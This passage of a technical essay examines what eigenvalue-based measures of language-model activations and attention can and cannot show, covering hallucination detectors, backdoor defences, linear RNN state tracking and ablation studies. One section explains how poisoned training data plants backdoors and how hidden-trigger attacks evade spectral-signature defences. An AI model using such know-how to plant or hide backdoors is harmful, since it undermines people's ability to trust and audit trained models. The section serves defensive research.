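| A | (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0), (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2, 0.5 | 0.50 |

Window B is window A rotated by 90 degrees. The model might be representing two candidate cities in A and two candidate years in B. All 22 of EigenTrack's descriptors would be the same for both windows, so no classifier based on them could show whether a researcher should check the place or the date.

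The difference matters because the weights stay fixed while a model answers questions, so its later layers always read the same directions. A component that reads the first coordinate receives four times as much variance in A as in B. A measure could safely ignore a rotation of the activations if someone also adjusted every later weight to compensate, because the model would then behave as before.

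EigenTrack also concatenates the activations of several layers, so the eigenvalues don't show in which layer the activity changed. The non-zero eigenvalues of C are those of HHᵀ / N. When H holds several layers side by side, HHᵀ is the sum of the layers' own token-by-token matrices, and two layers could exchange their activations without changing that sum.

A detector might still learn that wrong dates tend to flatten a particular model's spectrum more than wrong places do. It would have to learn such patterns from labelled failures, because no formula applied to the eigenvalues alone can recover which fact, feature or step was involved.

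### What a series of windows adds

According to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, single spectral snapshots "can be ambiguous", which is why EigenTrack's recurrent network reads a series of them. The series recovers some of the order of the tokens. For example, with windows of two tokens and the vectors a = (2, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (2, 0), the order a, b, c gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5 in both windows, without centring. If the order is b, a, c, the first window still gives 2 and 0.5, but the second gives 4 and 0 because it holds two identical vectors.

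A series can also help a researcher find when a change occurs. If the entropy jumps at a particular token, the researcher can read the text around it. Once the window is full, though, the jump might also come from the token that has just left the window.

The series of spectra doesn't identify an answer's content. Each spectrum depends only on HHᵀ, whose entries are the dot products of the token vectors, so it can contain information only about the vectors' lengths and the angles between them. Rotating every vector in an answer in the same way preserves these lengths and angles, so an answer that wavered throughout between cities could produce exactly the same series as one that wavered between years. Ettori and colleagues' network then reduces the series to a single output, which separates factual from hallucinated answers but doesn't identify the kind of error.

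### An attention operator and its transpose

Each attention weight links two particular tokens, and *Self-Attention as Transport* proves a limit on how much of that information singular values can preserve. The paper studies the attention operator M, which is the attention matrix with each column divided by the square root of the total attention that the column's token receives. Row i of M shows which tokens the i-th token draws on. Transposing M reverses every link, so if token i drew on token j, token j now draws on token i.

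A measure has the same value for M and Mᵀ if it depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of the symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2. This is the orientation-blindness theorem. If M has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then Mᵀ = VΣUᵀ, so both have the same singular values. They also have the same symmetric part, because swapping M and Mᵀ only changes the order of the sum.

Dahlem and colleagues give an example with two tokens.

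| | Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Rows of the symmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: the second token draws on the first | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, ½), (½, 0) |
| Mᵀ: the first token draws on the second | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 0 | (0, ½), (½, 0) |

No real attention head produces exactly this pair, because the weights in each row of an attention matrix add up to 1. More importantly, a model that writes from left to right never lets a token attend to a later one, so only M is possible in such a model. Dahlem and colleagues also prove that transpose-invariant measures, taken together, can distinguish any two operators unless one is the transpose of the other. Because the ban on attending to later tokens already rules out the transpose in left-to-right models, the theorem matters most for models such as BERT, in which tokens attend in both directions.

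Spectra of left-to-right models lose information in a different way, because singular values also stay the same when tokens exchange roles. Suppose two premise tokens each attend only to themselves, and two later conclusion tokens each give half their attention to themselves and half to one premise. In one head, each conclusion attends to the right premise, and in another, to the wrong one. Swapping the two premises turns one pattern into the other, so both have the same singular values and the same Laplacian eigenvalues (0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5). Each premise also receives the same total attention in both heads, so the features that LapEigvals uses are identical too. A researcher with only these numbers could not tell which head used the wrong premises.

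Attention weights also omit the content passed between tokens. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which carry each token's content, so two heads with identical weights can pass on different content. Binkowski and colleagues found that their classifier based on sink scores relied mostly on tokens with unusually long value vectors, although the scores are computed from the attention weights alone.

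### Which detectors the theorem covers

The theorem clearly applies to measures that symmetrise attention before computing a spectrum. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) symmetrises attention in its first equation, and Noël's Fiedler values are also computed from symmetrised attention.

LapEigvals is a less clear case. Dahlem and colleagues include it because, they say, it uses a symmetrised graph, but its Laplacian isn't symmetrised. In the earlier three-token example, its eigenvalues are −0.33, 0 and 0, while the same formula applied to the transposed attention matrix gives −0.67, 0.3 and 0.4. So LapEigvals can distinguish that matrix from its transpose, although it still can't detect the exchange of premises.

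The paper's introduction also lists EigenTrack among the affected detectors, but according to its more precise table of prior methods, the theorem "adds no constraint" for measures of hidden activations. A covariance matrix is symmetric by construction, because coordinate i varies with coordinate j exactly as j varies with i, so it contains no direction of flow between tokens for symmetrising to remove. EigenTrack loses direction earlier, when it sums the tokens' contributions to the covariance matrix regardless of their order.

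Some matrices keep the direction of attention. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) uses a magnetic Laplacian, which multiplies the weight from i to j by the complex number exp(iθ) and the weight from j to i by exp(−iθ). Transposing the attention matrix, which reverses every direction, replaces this Laplacian with its complex conjugate, which has the same eigenvalues. The matrix and its eigenvectors still contain the direction, but the eigenvalues alone do not.

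### The size of the asymmetry

Dahlem and colleagues propose adding a measure of how far M is from being symmetric. The asymmetry coefficient is

G = ‖(M − Mᵀ)/2‖ / ‖M‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (In practice they add a tiny constant to the denominator.) In the two-token example, G is about 0.71 for both M and Mᵀ. It measures how much asymmetry there is, but not which way the information flows.

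In a left-to-right model, G measures how much tokens draw on earlier tokens. In each pair of entries mirrored across the diagonal, one is zero, so G² is half the off-diagonal share of the sum of squared entries. G is 0 if every token attends only to itself, and it can't exceed 0.71.

A test of whether G helps detect hallucinations compared two classifiers, one trained on three measures of conductance and singular values, and the other on those measures plus the variation in G. In 5 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, adding the variation in G raised the length-controlled AUROC by an amount whose confidence interval excluded zero.

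| Model | Benchmark | Without G | With G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | HaluEval | 0.828 | 0.837 |
| Pythia-160M | TruthfulQA | 0.543 | 0.587 |
| Pythia-160M | MedHallu | 0.530 | 0.618 |
| BERT | TruthfulQA | 0.538 | 0.581 |
| Flan-T5, cross-attention | TruthfulQA | 0.538 | 0.562 |

Four of the five gains were over classifiers that barely beat guessing, and three of the five came from one small model. The Flan-T5 result is hard to interpret because cross-attention links two different texts and, according to the paper, G is undefined for the rectangular matrices this produces. Across all 15 combinations, the average gain was 0.012, and in one case adding G clearly lowered the score.

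In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, G raised the AUROC on HaluEval from 0.721 to 0.745 but didn't help on the other two benchmarks. The paper attributes the gain to "orientation information", which can't be right, since G is the same for an operator and its transpose.

Measures of hidden activations were the best general detectors in the study, with the highest or joint highest score in 7 of the 11 combinations where they applied. Dahlem and colleagues conclude that these measures detect unreliable answers but don't distinguish how they went wrong, because bottlenecked attention, diffuse attention and missing knowledge all change the activations in similar ways. This is plausible given what the eigenvalues omit, but the AUROCs behind it only compare hallucinated responses with factual ones, so they don't test whether the measures can distinguish one kind of failure from another.

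### Finding poisoned examples with an eigenvector

The name "spectral signature" comes from work that used the directions as well. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied image classifiers trained on data to which an attacker had added a few images with a small mark and a false label. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but gives the false label to any image with the mark.

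The defence examines one class at a time. It takes the network's internal vector for each training image in the class, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most. Each image's score is the square of its centred vector's projection onto v. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number that might be poisoned.

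The reason this works is visible in the covariance matrix. If a fraction ε of the images is poisoned, and the averages of the poisoned and clean vectors differ by Δ, the matrix for the mixture is

(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along Δ. If that is large enough, the top eigenvector points largely along Δ, and the poisoned images have the largest projections onto it. Tran and colleagues prove that removing the fraction ε of images with the largest projections removes nearly all the poisoned ones if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. With 10% of the images poisoned and σ² = 1, the guarantee requires a squared distance of at least 60, which adds at least 5.4 to the variance along Δ.

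The singular values changed too, as the paper shows for two attacks.

| Images in the class | Largest singular value | Second largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 1.07 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1.34 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 1.14 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 1.83 |

Someone who had the clean eigenvalues for comparison could infer that the class had changed, but would need the projections to identify which images to remove. In the eight attacks of the main results, each with 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, the defence left at most 7 poisoned images in the data. After retraining, the network gave marked images the attacker's label about as rarely as a network trained on clean data did. With 250 poisoned images, the defence was less reliable, leaving 57 in the worst case.

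The direction was essential for separating poisoned from clean images. The lengths of the vectors separated them only partly, and projections onto a random direction did no better.

The top eigenvector would also separate the two windows in the earlier example, since it is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. EigenTrack's singular value decomposition already defines the directions in activation space and a second set of vectors for how much each token contributes to each direction, but the detector doesn't keep either set.

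### When the top direction is the wrong one

The defence depends on the network representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and later work found that this doesn't always happen. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence against a subtler attack. In most of the pairs of classes tested, the defence detected none of the poisoned images, even though the defender knew which class to search. The poisoned and clean images had similar internal vectors. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the direction in which the vectors vary most can also be one in which clean examples naturally vary. Filtering along that direction then removes clean examples and raises the proportion that are poisoned. The paper's remedy is to estimate how clean data vary, using a method that a few bad examples can't distort, and to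 correct for that variation before filtering.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training images of cats without changing any labels, and the resulting network tended to classify images with hats as cats. Nothing in the data shows whether the hat is an attack or an ordinary feature that happens to accompany cats. An eigenvector can isolate the images with hats, but someone has to decide whether the hats are a problem.

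The same difficulty arises with hallucinations. *HaloScope* (2024) scores a model's unlabelled answers by their projections onto the top singular vectors of the activations, then uses the scores to train a classifier. Li and colleagues' implementation of the method uses labelled answers to determine how many directions to use and whether a large projection indicates truth or error. The choice of directions does matter. *HARP* (2025) reports that its detector, which projects activations onto a chosen subspace, performed significantly worse with a random subspace.

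For hallucinations, though, the most useful direction may have little variance. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared the last token's activations for factual and hallucinated texts across three models and three datasets. The direction between the two groups' averages accounted for less than 3% of the variance, yet projecting onto it gave an AUROC of 0.834. The averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along that direction, so the squared distance between them, ‖Δ‖², was at most about 2.6σ². The guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires at least 12σ², even if half the texts are hallucinated. The top eigenvector could still point towards the errors without meeting that condition, but with a gap this small there is no reason to expect it to.

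Lee and colleagues also report that removing this direction reduced detection to chance, at 0.499. This doesn't rule out other differences in the remaining activations, because their classifier was linear, and a linear classifier of this kind can't distinguish two groups once they have the same average. The groups could still differ in how they spread out, which a covariance spectrum measures.

One can instead look for directions in labelled pairs. *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering* (2025) compares a model's activations for hallucinated and truthful image captions, and calls the leading eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix "hallucination modes". Because a few eigenvalues dominate, it infers that hallucinations occupy a few structured directions. But ordinary activations also vary mostly along a few directions, so pairs of truthful captions might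 produce a similar spectrum. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that in such methods a high-variance direction "inherits the composition of the calibration examples". If the false captions mostly mention extra objects, the leading direction may represent mentioning objects, whether or not they are in the picture.

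## When an eigenvalue causes a failure

The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Some language models can't learn to compute it for long strings because of an eigenvalue. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved this and fixed the problem in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). Their work therefore shows what a successful explanation by eigenvalues requires.

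The models are linear recurrent networks, such as Mamba and DeltaNet. They keep a running state of fixed size, whereas a transformer compares every token with every earlier one. At each token, the network multiplies the state by a state-transition matrix and then adds a term, both of which depend on the token. The usual designs keep the eigenvalues of this matrix between 0 and 1.

### Parity with a single number

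In the simplest case, the state is one number h, which the network updates by

hₜ = a(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0,

where xₜ is the t-th input. The transition matrix is then just the number a, which is its own eigenvalue. To compute parity, the network should keep its state when it reads a 0, so a(0) = 1 and b(0) = 0. When it reads a 1, it should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which it does if a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are as follows.

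| Input | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 × 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 × 1 + 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 × 0 + 1 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is correct because the input has three ones.

Now suppose a(1) is 0.5. A run of ones takes the state to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. To two decimal places, the state rounds to 2.00 from the ninth 1 onwards, so a network with that precision can't distinguish nine ones from ten. If a(1) is 1, the state counts the ones, but it eventually outgrows the available precision, and the network also has to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones. Grazzi and colleagues prove that with finite precision and finitely many layers, a linear recurrent network can't compute parity at every length if its transition matrices have only real eigenvalues of zero or more.

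The formula also covers eigenvalues between these cases. At a(1) = −0.9, the state still alternates, but each further 1 moves it less. After 40 ones, the next one moves it by 0.015, and after 256, by about two trillionths. Woodward requires an explanation to let us answer "what if" questions, and this one does, since the formula gives the outcome for any eigenvalue.

Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet to [−1, 1] without adding computation. They trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. Besides parity, the tests included arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The scores below are from the best of three runs, where 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means no better than guessing.

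| Model | Range of eigenvalues | Parity | Clock arithmetic without brackets | Clock arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| Transformer | not applicable | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |

The parity results match the theorem. However, the transformer also failed, and it has no state-transition matrix, so a failure at parity isn't enough to infer a positive eigenvalue. Explaining the failure also requires knowing how the network computes.

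### The direction decides what the eigenvalue acts on

DeltaNet's transition matrix is I − βvvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 and β is a number. Its eigenvalue is 1 − β along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The original design keeps β between 0 and 1, and the extended design allows values up to 2.

For example, suppose the state is (5, 7, 9) and v points along (1, −1, 0). We ignore the term the network adds afterwards.

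| β | Eigenvalue along v | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (5, 7, 9) |
| 1 | 0 | (6, 6, 9) |
| 2 | −1 | (7, 5, 9) |

At β = 1 the matrix replaces each of the first two numbers with their average, which loses the difference between them. At β = 2 it swaps them. If β stays at 2 and v points along (0, 1, −1) instead, the matrix swaps the second and third numbers and gives (5, 9, 7). The eigenvalue therefore determines whether the network can swap two numbers, and the direction of v determines which two.

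Grazzi and colleagues tested this with a task that requires tracking the order of five items as they are rearranged. When each step swapped two items or did nothing, a one-layer DeltaNet with the extended eigenvalue range learned the task fully. A five-layer DeltaNet with the original range could handle sequences only slightly longer than those it was trained on. Mamba did poorly with either range. Its transition matrices are diagonal, so their eigenvectors are always the coordinate axes. Mamba can therefore shrink a coordinate or reverse its sign, but it can't exchange two coordinates, even with the extended range.

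Even when every step has the same eigenvalues, the directions can determine whether the network succeeds. At β = 2, the matrix is a reflection, and in a plane every reflection has the eigenvalues 1 and −1. Two successive reflections rotate the state by twice the angle between their directions. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the rotation is 120 degrees and the state returns to its starting point after three rotations, so the network can count in threes. If they are 90 degrees apart, the state returns after two rotations, which is enough only for parity. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting in threes requires a product of transition matrices with an eigenvalue that isn't a real number, and a rotation by 120 degrees has two of these. The eigenvalues of the product therefore explain the success, but they depend on the angle between the directions as well as on the eigenvalues of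 each step.

With the extended range, DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters predicted code and mathematics better, but the effect on ordinary language was small. The average score on a set of standard benchmarks fell from 46.1 to 45.8 for a DeltaNet with 340 million parameters and rose from 47.3 to 48.2 for a Mamba with 370 million. These results are consistent with the restriction on eigenvalues mainly affecting tasks that require tracking a changing state, such as the value of a variable in a program.

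One possible objection is that the researchers trained each network separately, so networks with different ranges also learned different directions. This objection doesn't apply to parity, because the theorem holds for any directions the network might learn.

### Eigenvalues the model uses and eigenvalues a researcher computes

The parity explanation works because the eigenvalue belongs to a matrix that the network applies to its state at every step, which scales part of the state by that eigenvalue. A designer can change the eigenvalue's permitted range without changing anything else in the formula.

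A transformer's layers don't multiply anything by the eigenvalues of a window's covariance matrix. A researcher calculates that matrix from vectors the layers have already produced. The eigenvalues could still summarise something that affects later layers, but any mathematical link between them and the outcome would depend on those layers' weights.

Attention is an intermediate case. Each head multiplies the tokens' value vectors by its attention matrix, but in a left-to-right model that matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the weights that tokens give themselves. They don't show which other tokens each token attends to. The Fiedler value comes from a symmetrised Laplacian, which the model never applies to its activations.

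*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) also uses eigenvalues, in this case of matrices built from the model's weights, to look for attention heads that copy. In a model with attention but no feed-forward layers, multiplying out a head's weights gives a matrix M with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Column j lists how much the head changes the score of each possible next token when it attends to token j. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens v raises the scores of that same mixture. Many large positive eigenvalues therefore suggest that the head copies what it attends to.

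Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, though. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1. A researcher can use the eigenvalues to choose heads for closer study, then read the individual entries or ablate the head to see what it does. M depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. It can help explain why a head tends to copy, but explaining one wrong answer requires knowing where the head attended.

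### Switching off induction heads

*Geometry of Reason* makes the most direct causal claim for a spectral signature of attention. According to its abstract, "causal ablation confirms the signature traces induction-head circuits". An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. For instance, if a proof has already used "lemma h1", the head raises the score of "h1" after the next "lemma".

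In the January 2026 version of the paper, Noël identified the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that scored highest on a test of copying. He set their query projections to zero while the model read valid proofs and measured how the spectrum changed. He repeated the procedure on other models, including Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B. The Fiedler value rose. He concludes that the signature is "a direct measurement of the health of the model's induction mechanisms".

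By two measures, ablating the heads made the spectrum look more like that of a valid proof, which is the opposite of what his theory predicts. Valid proofs are supposed to have higher Fiedler values, but the Fiedler value rose after ablation, and he describes this rise as a "loss of connectivity". HFER is supposed to be lower for valid proofs, but in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B it was highest when the heads were intact.

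The ablation method offers a simpler explanation. A head's attention depends on how its query compares with a key from each visible token. If the query is zero, all the comparisons are equal, so the head attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones. In the earlier three-token Laplacian example, even attention raises the Fiedler value from 0.3 to 0.5, and it gives exactly 0.5 for a text of any length. For a long text, that is almost the highest possible value, because the last token receives no attention from the others, which limits the Fiedler value of n tokens to 0.5n/(n − 1). Zeroing the query of almost any head with a less connected pattern would therefore tend to raise the layer's Fiedler value, whether or not the head was an induction head.

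The same limit casts doubt on some of the measurements. In a version of Qwen1.5 that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward components, the value rose from 0.533 to 0.552, which is possible only for a text of ten tokens or fewer. Either the proofs in that test were that short or the values came from a different Laplacian. In Phi-3.5-mini, the value rose from 0.493 to 0.505.

Noël doesn't report ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, which would have shown whether induction heads matter more than others. In one set of models in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026), disabling two random heads harmed performance on a reasoning test about as much as disabling the two heads thought to be responsible for that performance.

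Even a perfect version of this experiment would address only half of the causal claim. The experiment changed the spectrum of a model reading finished proofs, whose validity didn't depend on the model, so it can't show that the spectrum affects validity. To test that, Noël would have to make the altered model write proofs and count the errors. He acknowledges in his list of limitations that he did not test whether enforcing a smooth spectrum could make a model reason correctly.

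### Noise in the weights

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, measured errors in damaged versions of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They damaged one layer at a time by multiplying the weights of some of its units by random factors, then had the model name the pictures in a standard test for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They collected about 37 million naming attempts.

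They computed six "spectral" measures for each attempt. These describe the shape of the model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities it assigns to about 32,000 possible tokens, and none involves eigenvalues. One, spectral flatness, is usually defined as the geometric mean of the values divided by their ordinary mean, so it is 1 when all tokens are equally likely and close to 0 when a few dominate. It averaged 0.271 for correct names, 0.385 for related words (such as "dog" for "cat") and 0.831 for invented words unrelated to the target.

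Yang and colleagues call these signatures "mechanistically linked" to the errors. The damage to the weights certainly caused both the flatter distributions and the errors, just as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. But because the experiment varied this common cause, it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the flatness alone.

The output distribution is much closer to the error than an activation spectrum is, because the model's word comes from it. But the distribution's shape doesn't show which word has which probability. Suppose the correct word is "cat", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90, "dog" 0.06 and "mat" 0.04. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the most likely word wrong but leaves every measure of shape the same. Conversely, taking square roots and rescaling flattens the distribution to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, but a model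 that always outputs the most likely word would still output "cat". Flattening would matter if the model sampled from the distribution, because "cat" would then come up less often.

The study's strongest statistical evidence for the measures is that error types with similar signatures tend to occur under the same kinds of damage, with a correlation of −0.92 between spectral distance and co-occurrence. Some of this correlation may come from how the signatures are computed. If each type's signature is an average over the conditions that produce it, two types that arise under the same conditions will have similar signatures, whatever the measures are.

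### Spectra during training

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) tracked the covariance spectra of feed-forward activations while training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each feed-forward layer expands a token's vector, applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate, and projects the result back to the original size. Jha and Reagen computed one covariance matrix before the nonlinear function and another after it, using all the tokens in a training batch.

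One of the four measures is spectral entropy. Another is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which also estimates the number of directions in use. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and equals the number of directions if they share the variance evenly. The other two measure how much the leading eigenvalues dominate and how much the function changes the spectrum. All four depend only on relative sizes, so they avoid the problem with EigenTrack's sums.

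The nonlinear function raised both the entropy and the participation ratio. For example, four tokens might have the vectors (2, −2), (−2, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which all lie on one line, so the participation ratio is 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and turns the vectors into (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These vary in a second direction too, so their covariance matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 1.25 and 0.125, and the participation ratio rises to about 1.2.

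Jha and Reagen also varied the design of the models, including the nonlinear function, the normalisation layers and the training algorithm. GPT-2 models with GELU, a smoother function than ReLU, ended with a higher participation ratio and predicted text better. They conclude that stable spectral signatures "correlate with model's generalization ability". But they intervened on the design, which changes many things besides the spectrum. A smoother function might improve prediction for some other reason and flatten the spectrum as a side effect.

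A flatter spectrum accompanies better performance here, whereas Ettori and colleagues associate it with hallucination. The findings are compatible because the first compares different models over large batches of text, while the second compares short windows from a single model's answers. Together they show that a flat spectrum isn't a fault in itself.

### Changing the eigenvalues and the directions separately

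In DeltaNet, a researcher can change the eigenvalue and keep the direction, or change the direction and keep the eigenvalue, and compare the effects. A similar control would test a claim about hidden activations. The researcher would edit the activations of a window at some layer, let the model continue, and compare its error rate after each kind of edit.

The singular value decomposition of the centred activations, H = UΣVᵀ, makes it straightforward to edit the eigenvalues and the directions separately. Replacing Σ, which holds the singular values, changes only the eigenvalues, and rotating H changes only the directions.

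The four tokens in the first covariance example illustrate the edits.

| Edit | Vectors afterwards (and their negatives) | Eigenvalues | Spectral entropy | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2), (1, −1) | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Make the eigenvalues equal | (1.58, 1.58), (1.58, −1.58) | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.69 | 2.05 |
| Rotate by 18.4 degrees | (1.26, 2.53), (1.26, −0.63) | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 2.05 |
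| Exchange the two eigenvalues | (1, 1), (2, −2) | 4, 1 | 0.50 | 8 |

Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so the two edits should be compared at the same size. Rotating the directions by 90 degrees would make a total squared change of 40, almost 20 times that of equalising the eigenvalues, and could disrupt the model more for that reason alone. A rotation of 18.4 degrees is the same size as the eigenvalue edit.

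If equalising the eigenvalues produced many more false answers than a rotation of the same size, that would be good evidence that the spectrum matters. If the rotation did more harm, the directions would matter more. If both did about the same harm, the errors would probably come from disruption in general. Correcting false answers would be more convincing than causing them, since far more changes spoil a correct answer than fix a wrong one. If hallucination is a loss of structure, then giving the activations behind a false answer the spectrum typical of factual answers should sometimes restore the right answer, and more often than rotations of the same size do.

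Even a clear result could have another explanation, because equalising the eigenvalues strengthens some directions and weakens others, and those directions carry content. If one of them represents Paris, strengthening it may make the model say "Paris" because of what the direction means and not because the spectrum is flatter. The exchange in the last row of the table helps separate these explanations. It keeps the same directions and eigenvalues but changes which direction has which eigenvalue, so a theory based only on the spectrum predicts no effect on the error rate. A researcher can also reach the same entropy by many different edits. If those edits have very different effects on the error rate, "raising the entropy" isn't a single intervention, and the question of what it causes has no single answer.

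Steering, which Ferrando and colleagues used to make a model refuse questions, is one existing method that comes close to part of this control. Adding the same steering vector to every token's activation in the window shifts the average by that vector, so the centred activations and their covariance spectrum at that layer stay the same. A refusal produced this way would show that a model's behaviour can change while that spectrum does not, although the spectra of later layers might change.

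Damping activations along selected "hallucination modes" changes eigenvalues, but the method uses labelled examples to choose those directions. If errors fall, the reason may be the choice of directions rather than the change in eigenvalues. To test this, a control could damp the same number of other directions with equal variance by the same amount, which would change the eigenvalues in the same way so that only the directions differed.
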